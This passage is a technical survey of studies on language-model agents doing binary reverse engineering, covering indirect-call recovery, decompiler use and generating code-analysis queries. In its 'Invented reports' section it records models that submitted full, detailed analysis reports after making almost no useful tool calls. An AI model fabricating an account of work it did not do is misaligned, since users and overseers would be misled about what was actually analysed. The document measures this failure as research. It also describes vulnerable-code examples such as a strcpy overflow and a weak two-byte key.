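Agents that did more work did not get better results. In the static regime, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 330 turns per binary and Claude Opus 5 averaged 93, and average costs across the five agents ranged from $0.24 to $12.48 per binary.

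With the wider access, the five agents together gained 55 passes and lost 54. The logs contain both helpful and harmful uses of it. Agents sometimes found the relevant functions directly in downloaded source code and documentation, so they did not have to reconstruct them. But GPT-5.6 Sol often concentrated on rebuilding or interpreting source code and examined the binary less closely. In several runs, Claude Opus 5 drew wrong conclusions from source code that did not match the binary. Public source code could never match completely, because the researchers had added calls and functions.

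Running the binary also had mixed effects. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash benefited from running it to confirm candidate targets. Other agents became too cautious and reported only targets they had seen the program call. An agent with four processor cores and three hours will observe fewer targets than fuzzing finds in 24 hours on 96 cores, so reporting only observed targets misses some. The regime adds internet access, new tools and execution together, so its results cannot show the effect of any one alone.

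Chance may also account for some of the changes, because each agent attempted each binary only once per regime. If the two regimes were equally good and each changed result were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.6 Sol's 17 to 7 would occur about 6% of the time. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 21 to 10, the figure is about 7%. Both calculations treat the two compiled versions of a program as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Repeating the static regime would have shown how many results change without any new access. The gains from tools over the model-only prompt are much too large for chance to explain.

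The table compares models that ran in different harnesses, which adds another uncertainty. The researchers therefore also ran two of the models in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 23% to 16% in the static regime and from 27% to 18% in the open world. GLM-5.3 Flash barely changed, going from 25% to 24% in the static regime and staying at 22% in the open world. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran only in OpenCode, so its score might differ in another harness.

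### How agents miss targets

With static tools, most wrong answers missed confirmed targets but added no false ones detectable with the answer key. This was true of all 25 wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 of the 17 from Claude Opus 5. Missed targets are easier to catch with this key, since most false targets can be detected only at the injected calls. But no agent with tools reported a decoy. The two weakest agents also often failed to finish. GLM-5.3 Flash had 31 incomplete results and GPT-5.6 Luna had 21.

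The researchers looked for patterns in the cases that every agent failed and give a detailed example of each. One recurring error is to mistake where a pointer comes from. In the XML library libxml2, a call takes its target from a fixed place in memory, at address 1380e0. The binary contains a relocation, an instruction to the operating system's loader, that fills this place with the address of the memory-allocation function `malloc` when the program starts. `malloc` belongs to an external library, so some agents reported no target inside the binary, and others reported the small stub through which the program reaches `malloc`. But the program later replaces the address:

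```
d71b9:  lea  rsi, [d7130]     ; take the address of function d7130
7674e:  mov  [1380e0], rsi    ; store it in the slot
17103:  call [1380e0]         ; call whatever the slot now holds
```

The correct target is the function at d7130. The relocation accurately gave the initial value at 1380e0, but that value was later replaced. An agent could have found the replacement by searching for instructions that write to 1380e0.

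Agents also recognise a group of function pointers but then match a call to the wrong member or the wrong object. Another call in libxml2 reads a pointer at offset 0xf0 in a structure. The optimising compiler had combined the writes to two neighbouring fields, so the program packs the addresses d1a80 and ceed0 into a single 16-byte register and stores them together, starting at offset 0xe8. A search for ordinary eight-byte writes to offset 0xf0 would find nothing. Each address takes up eight bytes, so d1a80 is stored at 0xe8 and ceed0, the correct target, at 0xf0. More than one agent found the right pair of functions but chose d1a80. To choose between them, the agents needed to know the order in which the packing instruction arranges its inputs.

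In other cases the evidence is spread over several functions. A call in njs, a JavaScript engine, has four confirmed targets. It takes the pointer from an object that the function receives as an argument, so the function itself does not show where the pointer comes from, and some agents gave up there. Stronger agents traced the object and found three targets, but all of them omitted the fourth, at 53150. Related functions and a relocation show that 53150 is the default value of the field. The code around the call seems to rule it out:

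```
714b0:  mov  rcx, [r13+0x18]  ; load the pointer
714b4:  cmp  rcx, [c0fa8]     ; compare it with the default, 53150
714ce:  je   71500            ; if equal, jump away
714d0:  ...                   ; prepare the arguments
714d9:  call rcx

71508:  je   714d0            ; after another test, possibly jump back
```

The program can call 53150 even when the pointer equals the default. The jump at 714ce appears to skip the call in that case, but the code at 71500 performs another test and may jump back to 714d0 with the pointer unchanged. An agent that follows the branch for only one step will discard a correct candidate.

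The disassembly was correct in all three examples. One analysis needed a further search, another needed the exact meaning of an instruction, and the third needed to follow a longer path through the code. *ICALL-BENCH* does not count how often each kind of error occurred, so these examples do not show which is most common.

### Indexing pointers by field

Claude Opus 5 was the only agent to pass 11 of the difficult binaries, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one to pass 6 others. In the image library OpenJPEG, one of those 11, Claude Opus 5 scanned the whole binary for instructions that store function addresses and indexed the results by their offset within a structure. It could then look up the possible targets of any call by the offset the call reads from. For a call through offset 0x30, the index gave five functions, including all three that fuzzing had confirmed. The other two may be false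 positives or real targets that fuzzing never reached, and the scoring rule does not distinguish between these cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol used a similar method on wabt, a set of tools for the WebAssembly format. C++ compilers usually give each class with functions that subclasses can override a table of pointers, called a vtable, in which a given function always has the same position. The agent worked out which classes a call could involve, then collected the function at the relevant position in each class's vtable. It found all 11 confirmed targets and gave exactly the right set of targets for all eight injected calls with known answers in that binary.

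Conventional static analysers follow pointers in a similar way but use fixed rules. Gao and Yin's BinDSA tracks which fields hold which pointers and carries that information between functions. On eight C programs, it averaged 0.75 precision and 0.93 recall, measured against the targets observed at run time. It took 20 seconds on bzip2, whereas the fastest agent in *ICALL-BENCH* averaged 33 minutes per binary.

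Yet BinDSA passed none of the 100 binaries. The all-or-nothing rule only partly explains this, because BinDSA also satisfied the conditions at just 6.32% of the individual call sites with known targets. Half of the programs are in C++, and Gao and Yin acknowledge that BinDSA handles vtables poorly. It also loses track of pointers when a program calculates an array position at run time. *ICALL-BENCH* does not report how much either weakness contributed. It tested no other conventional analyser, so the result gives little idea of how the best combination of conventional tools would compare with an agent.

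Li and colleagues' FACET uses a language model only for cases that its fixed rules leave open. The rules identify the field that a call reads and collect the functions that the program stores there. The model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, can choose only from a list of candidates. On the 14 C programs, the rules alone reached an F1 of 0.642, and adding the model raised this to 0.708. SEA, which relies on the model to judge each pair of a caller and a possible target, reached 0.312 with the same model. Much of SEA's deficit came from its parser, which recognised fewer than half of the call sites before the model was used. On the call sites that the parser did recognise, SEA's F1 was 0.509.

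FACET depends on debug information, which is a set of records that a compiler can add to describe the program's structures and variables. When Li and colleagues removed this information from two programs, FACET could no longer improve on the basic pointer analysis it starts from. The binaries in *ICALL-BENCH* have no debug information, so the agents had to infer the layout of each structure from the instructions that use it.

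## Nine models using a decompiler on two programs

On the large binaries of *ICALL-BENCH*, every model did better with tools than with the full disassembly in its prompt. *Humans vs. Machines*, published the same month, reports the opposite for weaker models on two small programs, which they understood better when the prompt contained all the decompiled code than when they had to fetch it through a tool loop. The strongest models did about equally well either way. The researchers ran each model five times in each setup, so their results also show how much scores vary when the tools stay the same.

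### Two programs, seven points each

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) wrote the two programs for *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of 48 human reverse engineers, half of them novices. Each program has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of source code. Each protects a secret text, the flag, and the analyst must explain in a written report how an attacker could read it.

The first program, RPC, is a server that accepts commands in a format combining Base64 encoding, run-length compression and the TEA cipher. Only the administrator can load the flag. An analyst has to find the administrator's name in the code, notice that the password's protection depends on a random number derived from the clock, and work out which command bytes load the file.

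The second program, Secrets, stores encrypted files for several users. One command fails to check file paths, so `show ../admin/.shadow` prints a hash, or short fingerprint, of the administrator's key. The key depends on two bytes, so there are only 65,536 possible keys. An attacker can try each one until the hash matches, then decrypt the flag.

A report on RPC earns one point for each of the three algorithms it names. The other four points are for the administrator's credentials, the clock-based randomness, the encryption of the data and the operation that reads the flag. On Secrets, two points are for algorithms and three are for the hash file, the weak key and the path flaw. Two more points are easier to earn, because the report only has to mention that the program manages files and can encrypt them.

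The rubric awards points for correct statements but deducts none for false ones, so it measures something like recall but not precision. In the human study, a language model suggested a buffer overflow in RPC that does not exist, and three participants reported it. This rubric would not deduct points for that error.

### Five runs with identical tools

Each agent could use 61 tools from the decompiler IDA, for example to decompile a function, list its callers or read text strings. No tool could run the program. The prompt described the challenge without suggesting a strategy, and the models ran at temperature 0.

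Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the 630 reports from all arrangements, checking 4,410 points in total. Three people reviewed a sample of 200 of its judgements, and it agreed with their consensus 94.5% of the time. At that rate, it misjudges about two points in every five reports. If those errors were independent, they alone would give the scores of equally good reports a standard deviation of about 0.6.

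The table shows mean scores out of seven, with standard deviations. The human scores come from the earlier study and are ranked separately for each program by points per minute.

| Model or group | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-ranked people | 6.7 ± 0.5 | 5.5 ± 0.7 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 ± 1.1 | 3.3 ± 0.8 |
| Ten lowest-ranked people | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.7 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.0 |
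| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 ± 0.5 | 6.0 ± 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 ± 2.2 | 3.2 ± 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6.6 ± 0.5 | 6.2 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 3.6 ± 1.7 | 2.2 ± 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 3.2 ± 1.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 2.0 ± 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (open-weight) | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.4 ± 1.5 |

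A statistical test ruled out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored more than one point below the top ten people on either program. These models took about 11 minutes on average, while the high-performing people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

Two things complicate the comparison with people. Basque and colleagues gave every participant a language model's help on one of the two programs, and the ranking covers all 48 participants, so the top ten may include some who had help. The source code of both programs was also public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it.

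Some models' scores vary much more between runs than others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro's standard deviation on RPC equals its mean. Scores of 0, 0, 3, 3 and 5, for example, would produce those figures, so a single run could have suggested that it understood most of the program or none of it. Grading errors are too small to explain this. IDA and its tools were the same in every run, so most of the variation must come from the model's tool calls and what it wrote.

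Llama 3.3, by contrast, scored 0 in every run on RPC and 2 in every run on Secrets. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6 in every run on Secrets, so both models have a standard deviation of 0 on that program.

### Original source code through the same tools

The researchers then changed the setup in two ways to find out what limited the weaker agents. In the first experiment, they made the decompile tool return a function's original source code, with its real names and types. The models, prompts and other tools stayed the same.

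Scores rose by an average of 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets across the nine models. With five runs in each condition, no single model's change was large enough to rule out chance. A decompiler can hardly do better than return the original source, so these gains are roughly the most that a better decompiler would have added in this loop.

The three strongest models gained less than 0.3 points on either program, but the share of functions they needed to open fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets.

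Strong agents can manage without a decompiler. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) gave two agents a disassembler, a debugger and other tools, and tested them on 24 reverse-engineering tasks from 2025 competitions. Claude Code solved 15 tasks with a decompiler and 17 without one, while Codex solved 14 either way. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in any of up to three attempts, so a difference of two tasks may be chance.

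In one of these tasks, the decompiler misled several agents. Its output suggested that the program checked the input with a function that it never runs. The agents analysed this decoy and derived a wrong answer from it. Claude Code failed the task with the decompiler and solved it in 11 minutes without it.

### The whole program in the prompt

In the second experiment, the researchers removed the tool loop and put the whole program in the prompt, either as the output of one of four decompilers (IDA, Ghidra, r2dec and angr) or as IDA's disassembly. The table shows the change in mean score relative to the original tool loop, with the source-code experiment in the first row for comparison.

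| What changed | All nine models, RPC | All nine, Secrets | Six open-weight, RPC | Six open-weight, Secrets | Three proprietary, RPC | Three proprietary, Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code through the loop | +0.80 | +0.58 | +0.67 | +0.77 | +1.07 | +0.20 |
| IDA decompilation in prompt | +2.09 | +0.84 | +2.73 | +1.37 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Ghidra decompilation in prompt | +1.93 | +0.20 | +2.60 | +0.57 | +0.60 | −0.53 |
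| angr decompilation in prompt | +1.93 | +0.40 | +2.17 | +0.50 | +1.47 | +0.20 |
| r2dec decompilation in prompt | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.03 | +0.67 | −0.53 |
| IDA disassembly in prompt | +0.51 | −0.51 | +0.43 | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.87 |

The open-weight models improved significantly on both programs when given IDA's decompilation. The average score of Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, rose from 3.2 to 6.8 on RPC. With Ghidra's output, Gemma 4 earned full marks on all five reports, an average of 7.0. As a group, the proprietary models did not improve significantly with any decompiler's output.

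That difference depends more on how well each model already did than on whether it was open-weight or proprietary. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 started at 6.8 and 6.6 on RPC, so together they could gain at most 0.6 points. With angr's output, the three proprietary models gained 1.47 points on average, or about 4.4 in total, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have gained at least 3.8 points and averaged 6 or more. Gemini, a weak proprietary model, seems to have benefited as the weak open-weight models did, while Kimi K3, the strong open-weight model, had almost no room to improve on RPC.

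In a typical run, the strongest agents opened 96% of the functions on RPC and 88% on Secrets. They mostly jumped between functions that do not call each other, and they rarely returned to one they had already read. The researchers call this "greedy fetching". By the end, the model's context contained much of what a full prompt would have provided at the start.

Some strong models did worse without the tool loop. GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 both lost points on Secrets when given r2dec's output, and Kimi K3 also lost points when given disassembly. But the loop had given them IDA's decompiled code, so the poorer format may explain these losses just as well as the lack of tools.

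Five runs per condition is a small sample for conclusions about single models, so the group averages, which pool many more runs, are safer evidence. To compare the loop with the prompt, the researchers pooled the five scores from each and counted how many of the 252 ways to split them into two groups of five gave a difference at least as large as the real one. Even if every score in one group beats every score in the other, two splits qualify, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/252, or 0.8%. The study made 90 such comparisons and corrected for their number. Fifteen stayed significant, all with no overlap between the two groups' scores. If only 14 comparisons had shown no overlap, probably none would have stayed significant after the correction.

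### How many real programs fit

The researchers decompiled 4,000 real binaries with IDA and counted the tokens to see how often a whole program fits in a model's context window. They took 1,000 binaries each from Windows system files, Linux system files, popular Windows applications, and popular Linux applications.

For models with context windows of at least one million tokens, the decompiled code filled or exceeded the window for 1.9% of Linux system binaries and 39.1% of Windows application binaries. For Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the two models that can run on a single graphics processor, the figures were 20.5% of Linux application binaries and 66.6% of Windows application binaries. Disassembly takes about twice as many tokens as decompiled code, so fewer programs fit when disassembled.

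These shares overstate how practical the whole-program approach is. A program that takes up 99% of the window counts as fitting, although it leaves almost no room for anything else. The sample also leaves out packed programs and those built on frameworks such as Electron, where a decompiler would mostly show code other than the application's own.

RPC and Secrets fall far below these limits. Even in the tool loop, where the descriptions of 61 tools take up space, no model had filled more than 14.1% of its context window on average by the end of its runs on either program, so running out of context does not explain the weaker agents' failures.

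### Invented reports

Seventeen runs scored zero, most of them from three models on RPC. Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.3 each scored zero in all five runs, and gpt-oss-120b must have scored zero in four, since its mean was 0.2.

In 12 of the 17 runs (70.6%), the model made at most two tool calls that could have returned useful information about the program, but still submitted a full, detailed report. All 12 runs came from open-weight models. In the other five, the model made more calls but learned nothing useful from the results or never submitted an answer. The failing agents used a third of their calls to read text strings, while the proprietary models used about a third to decompile functions.

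The tools did not cause the problem in these 12 runs. A harness could flag such reports by checking how many functions the model opened.

Counting zero scores may miss some invented reports. On Secrets, a model could earn two points by guessing that the program manages and encrypts files. Llama 3.3 scored exactly 2 in all five runs and may have guessed this way, but the mean scores do not show which two points it earned.

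### Is searching the burden?

The researchers suggest that the tool loop makes extra work for weaker models. A model has to choose which functions to open, recover from failed calls and combine fragments scattered through a long exchange, most of which is unnecessary when it is given a full listing.

Gemma 4 provides the best evidence. It used its tools on RPC, where its context grew from 7.2% to 14.1% of a 256,000-token window, adding about 18,000 tokens of tool calls, tool output and its own text. It still averaged only 3.2 points. When it was given the same decompiler's output in one piece, it averaged 6.8. The quality of the decompiled code cannot explain the gain, because IDA produced the code in both cases.

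The averages over all models are harder to interpret. On RPC, putting decompiled code in the prompt added 2.09 points, while providing the original source code through the tool loop added only 0.80, even though source code is easier to understand. This comparison does not by itself show that how the code is delivered matters more than its quality, because pasted code reaches every model, while a model that never calls the decompile tool cannot benefit from better output. Some of the 2.09 points therefore come from models that had hardly used the tools, which is a different problem from searching badly.

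Removing the loop was not enough either, because the models needed the code in a form they could interpret. Pasting in disassembly also removed the need to search, but it brought no significant improvement across the nine models on either program.

Among open-weight models, runs with more tool calls scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.8 on RPC and 0.6 on Secrets. The proprietary models showed no clear relationship. More calls may have helped the open-weight models, but better models may also make more calls.

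The two experiments changed both whether the model had to choose what to open and whether it had to combine fragments. A harness that decompiled all 26 functions and returned them one at a time, without waiting for requests, would help separate these explanations. If Gemma 4 still scored about 3, the main difficulty would be combining fragments, but if it scored close to 7, the main difficulty would be choosing what to open.

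### Where stronger agents fail

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines failures on a wider range of tasks. It tests nine proprietary models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, using a harness in which a planning model directs other models that call the tools. A run succeeds only if it finds the correct flag, so an invented report counts as a failure.

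The study divides the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to submitting the flag. Fixed rules detect the mechanical stages, such as running a disassembler. For the stages that require understanding, a language model reads the log without being told whether the run succeeded, and must quote evidence for each stage it credits. Its verdicts on these stages matched a human expert's in 53 of 60 cases, and it was stricter in six of the seven disagreements.

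Of the 88 challenges, 61 come from NYU-CTF, the harder of two collections. The table shows how many runs on these challenges reached some of the stages.

| Stage | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed the program's structure with a disassembler or decompiler | 64% | 82% |
| Understood the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the core algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Stated what a valid input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
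| Built a program to compute the answer | 81% | 54% |

In unsolved runs, models used disassemblers and decompilers more often than in solved runs and understood the relevant branches equally often, but they recognised what the code computes less often. If finding the right code had been the main obstacle, they should also have understood the relevant branches less often.

The other collection, picoCTF, is weaker evidence about analysis. Only 6% of its solved runs reached the first stage in the table, and Claude Opus 4.7 could give 2 of the 27 flags from the challenge descriptions alone.

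These failures are closer to the runs in which a model retrieved code but failed to understand it than to the 12 invented reports in *Humans vs. Machines*. The proprietary agents in that paper also always made substantial use of their tools. A full listing can therefore remove an obstacle for weak models that strong models don't have, but the code itself is still difficult.

Half of the 852 failed runs ended because they ran out of budget. To test whether more budget would help, Benkraouda and colleagues raised it from $3 to $5 per challenge. Claude Opus 4.7 then solved 14% of 28 challenges on which it had previously run out, and GPT-5 solved 10% of 29. The coding model Codex instead gave up in 98% of its failures. When told to persist, it solved 15% of 47 challenges. These small gains may overstate the effect of the changes, because the study did not rerun the failures unchanged to see how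 many would succeed on a second attempt.

The logs also show that agents in failed runs got stuck repeating earlier commands and analysing the whole binary again, while agents in successful runs moved on from reading code to writing a script that computes the flag. On NYU-CTF, GPT-5 repeated its analysis 9.6 times per run on average, compared with 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Going back to code can be useful. In the comparison with people, typically 86% of the best analysts' function views on RPC were of functions they had already seen. But these analysts also renamed functions and added comments in IDA as they worked, so the code was more informative on the second reading than on the first. The best agents had the same editing tools but never used them, and an agent that decompiles an unedited function again normally gets exactly the same text.

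## Turning plain-language questions into code queries

Decompilers and disassemblers return code for a model to read. Other analysis tools compute the answer to a question about a program, such as which inputs can reach a risky function, but someone first has to write the question in the tool's query language. An April 2026 experiment compared three ways for a language model to do this: writing the query directly, filling in a fixed form that ordinary code turned into a query, or calling tools in a loop. The form gave the most correct answers. The tool loop gave the fewest and used the most tokens.

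### A program as a graph

The open-source analysis tool Joern stores a program as a code property graph. According to Joern's *Code Property Graph*, the nodes are parts of the program, such as functions, variables and calls, and labelled arrows connect them. For example, an arrow labelled CONTAINS runs from a function to each of its local variables. Nodes also have attributes, such as a name and a type. The graph combines the code's syntax, the order in which statements can run and the flow of data between them.

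Take this made-up function:

```c
void processOrder(char *item, int count) {
    char line[64];
    strcpy(line, item);
    printf("%d x %s\n", count, line);
}
```

The library function `strcpy` copies text without checking whether it fits, so an item name of 64 characters or more would overwrite neighbouring memory. A reviewer might ask which parameters of `processOrder` reach a call to `strcpy`. In Joern's query language, CPGQL, the question becomes:

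```
def source = cpg.method.name("processOrder").parameter
def sink = cpg.call.name("strcpy").argument
sink.reachableBy(source).l
```

The first line selects the function's parameters, and the next selects the arguments of every call to `strcpy`. The last line follows the data-flow arrows and lists the parameters that reach those arguments. The query returns `item`, because `count` goes only to `printf`. Joern's *Data-Flow Steps* has a query with the same structure, which finds that a program's command-line arguments reach a text comparison.

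Joern does the tracing, so the model only has to express the question correctly in CPGQL. This is still difficult because CPGQL is rare in training data. Lekssays (2026) notes in *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* that models often use functions that do not exist in CPGQL.

### One question, three roles

A model that writes the query has to produce all three lines itself. If it swaps `source` and `sink` in the last line, the query will probably still run but return nothing, and a user could take the empty list to mean the code is safe.

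With the form, the model only fills in fields. The researchers' form offers five types of query, ten output columns and three kinds of endpoint for a data flow. For the question about `processOrder`, a simplified version might look like this:

```json
{
  "query_type": "data_flow",
  "source": {"kind": "parameter", "method": "processOrder"},
  "sink":   {"kind": "argument", "call": "strcpy"}
}
```

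A hand-written program then translates the form into CPGQL, always in the same way. The model can still put the wrong name in a field, but it can no longer make CPGQL syntax errors.

In the tool loop, the model might first request the parameters of `processOrder` and receive `item` and `count`. It might then request all calls to `strcpy`, pick the relevant one, request the data flows into it and write `List("item")` as its answer. At every step it must choose a tool and interpret the result.

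The benchmark has 20 tasks. Seven ask about a program's structure, seven about data flow, and six combine the two. The researchers tested two sizes of two open-weight model families, Qwen (7 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama (8 and 70 billion). Each model attempted each task three times in each role at temperature 0, for a total of 720 trials. They excluded Llama 70B's 60 tool-loop trials, leaving 660, because their software rejected some of the model's tool calls as malformed.

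An answer counted as correct if it matched the output of a reference query. Comparing the queries' text would have been too strict, because only 26.7% of Qwen 72B's queries matched the reference text, but 43.3% returned the right result.

### What the form improved

The table shows how many of Qwen 72B's trials were correct.

| Role of the model | All 60 trials | Structure (21) | Data flow (21) | Combined (18) |
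|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the query | 26 (43.3%) | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Fills in the form | 35 (58.3%) | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Runs a tool loop | 15 (25.0%) | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The form led to nine more correct answers, eight of them on data-flow tasks. It has fields for the two ends of a flow, so the model only had to name them. The form did not improve results on the combined tasks. Llama 70B improved by 25 percentage points when it filled in the form instead of writing the query.

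For Qwen 72B, the tool loop used about eight times as many tokens as the form on average and four times as many at the median. Single trials ranged from 3,081 to 42,790 tokens. The loop took 32 seconds on average, while the other two roles took less than 5. In 8 of the 60 trials, the model reached the ten-step limit without giving an answer.

The form was also consistent from run to run. With it, Qwen 72B solved 11 tasks in all three runs and two more in one run each, so its pass^3 was 55% and its pass@3 was 65%. With the tool loop, it solved four tasks in all three runs and two others in only some runs, and the form solved all six.

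The small models often failed to fill in the form correctly. Only 65.0% of Qwen 7B's attempts and 53.3% of Llama 8B's led to a query that ran. Most of the others were not valid JSON (the form's text format) or broke the form's rules, such as which values a field may hold. When the same models wrote CPGQL directly, at least 98.3% of their queries ran, but most returned the wrong result. The form still raised their accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Its failures are also easier to handle, because a harness can detect an invalid form and prompt the model again, whereas the result of a wrong query looks like a normal answer.

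Software can prevent many formatting errors. Guided decoding blocks any token that would break the format. Another method is to simplify the format. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a system where models write a plan in YAML, a format with little punctuation, and a compiler converts it to JSON. Between 99% and 100% of the resulting JSON was valid. The remaining errors were missing steps and wrong values, which no format check can catch.

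### Errors that add up over several steps

The researchers suggest that the tool loop did badly because errors accumulate. Qwen 72B made 3.9 tool calls per trial on average. Suppose that a run has four steps, that each is right with probability 0.9, and that one error spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

$$0.9^4 = 0.6561 \approx 66\%$$

This assumes that the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that the model never recovers from an error. The 66% is still far above the 25% that the loop achieved. Each step would have to be right only about 71% of the time for a four-step run to succeed 25% of the time. The experiment did not measure the accuracy of single steps, so the idea that errors compound remains a hypothesis.

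The logs show that the model sometimes drew a false conclusion from a long, partly relevant result, or kept collecting context without answering the question. Occasionally a tool returned the correct result, but the model misread or reformatted it in its final answer.

The same formula also shows how much a better model can gain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level. For a success rate of 50% and a step accuracy of $p$, the length is

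$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives about 6.6 steps at 90% accuracy and 69 at 99%. A loop that fails with one model may therefore work well with another that makes fewer mistakes per step.

An agent's ability to recover from errors also matters. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with a simple model that uses assumed rather than measured probabilities. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs are still going if the agent never recovers, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error.

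One mistake often makes another more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that difference may arise because failed edits are more common on hard tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports, from a small sample, that agents seldom notice or recover from their first mistake.

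*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 agent runs, allows a direct check of the formula. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have solved $0.758^4 \approx 33\%$ of tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%. The average over all ten models, however, fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the formula's $0.763^4 \approx 34\%$. Some models therefore probably did better on long tasks than the formula predicts.

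### Was the comparison fair?

The four models in the query experiment date from 2024, and newer ones use tools much better, as their large gains in *ICALL-BENCH* show. The loop's poor result may be due more to these older models than to tool loops in general.

The form also had an advantage because the researchers wrote both it and the benchmark, and it could express every benchmark task. A reviewer's question might not fit any of the five query types, and a programmer would then have to extend the form and its translator before the model could turn the question into a query.

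Scoring was stricter for the loop. In the other two roles, Joern ran the model's query and the researchers compared the output with the reference query's. The loop ended in a text answer, which could be marked wrong because of its formatting. When the researchers also accepted partly matching answers, Qwen 72B's score in the loop rose from 25.0% to 35.0%. That is still below the 43.3% it achieved by writing queries, so formatting doesn't explain the whole gap. Llama 70B's loop trials were excluded, so this comparison rests on a single large model.

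Sixty trials are also less evidence than they seem, because they repeat the same 20 tasks at temperature 0. Qwen 72B solved seven tasks only with the form and none only in the loop. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. The form's advantage over writing queries is less certain for this model. It solved three tasks only with the form and none only by writing queries, a split that would occur by chance 25% of the time. But the form also did better with the other three models.

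One arrangement is missing, in which a model explores the program with tools and then submits a filled-in form as its answer. This would separate the effect of exploring from the effect of writing the answer as free text.

Lekssays built a similar system, codebadger, which offers Joern's analyses to a model as ready-made tools. To trace data from one place to another, the model names a tool and supplies a few values, and fixed code writes the CPGQL. Each call is like a small form, but the model can use one result to choose the next question. Another tool runs CPGQL queries that the model writes itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used both kinds of tool to examine GGML, a library with 8,667 functions, without reading all of its code. It also found a previously unreported buffer overflow in the image library libtiff. A single query could not have done either job. These are case studies, though, and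 Lekssays did not test the model without the tools.

### Forms in other languages

A form helps less when the model already knows the target language well. SQL, the standard language for databases, is far more common than CPGQL. *SQLStructEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,034 database questions, ten times each. The model answered 74.2% correctly when it wrote SQL directly and 78.5% when it filled in a form that a compiler turned into SQL.

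The queries varied more when the model filled in the form than when it wrote them directly. Zhou and colleagues counted how many differently constructed queries the model produced for each question, ignoring details such as spacing, and found an average of 2.5 with the form and 1.9 with direct writing. A compiler always translates the same form into the same query, but the model filled in the form differently from run to run. Among the correct queries, though, agreement was somewhat higher with the form.

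Newer models still struggle with rare query languages. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) tested two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on 50 tasks that required refining a query for the code analyser CodeQL. Each agent succeeded in 14 tasks from scratch. Given known refinement patterns, Codex succeeded in 28 and Claude Code in 31. *ARQ* (2026) also observes that modern models can struggle with CodeQL's syntax, probably because they saw little of it in training. Its agents write their own queries, which a language server checks for syntax errors.

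A form can be too restrictive for more complicated tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares two versions of a system that carries out tasks on websites. In one, the model writes a plan in a fixed JSON format, and in the other it writes a Python program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the plans succeeded in 66.9% of tasks and the programs in 82.4%. Programs helped most on two shopping sites, where they raised the success rate by 28.0 and 22.2 percentage points. Tasks on those sites often involve going through several pages of results and filtering or ranking them. On a discussion site where the plans already worked well, programs added only 1.9 points. A form would limit code analysis in the same way if a question needed loops or calculations that the form cannot express.

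### The cost of the tool-calling format

Tool loops may also reduce accuracy because models have to call tools in a set format. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separated this loss from the benefit of running the tools. Their May 2026 experiment used school arithmetic problems and questions about short texts, not code. The arithmetic set had 500 problems, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences added.

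The researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time. The table shows the percentage of arithmetic problems that each model solved.

| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning without tools | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-calling format, but no tools | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Tool calls that return only a placeholder | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

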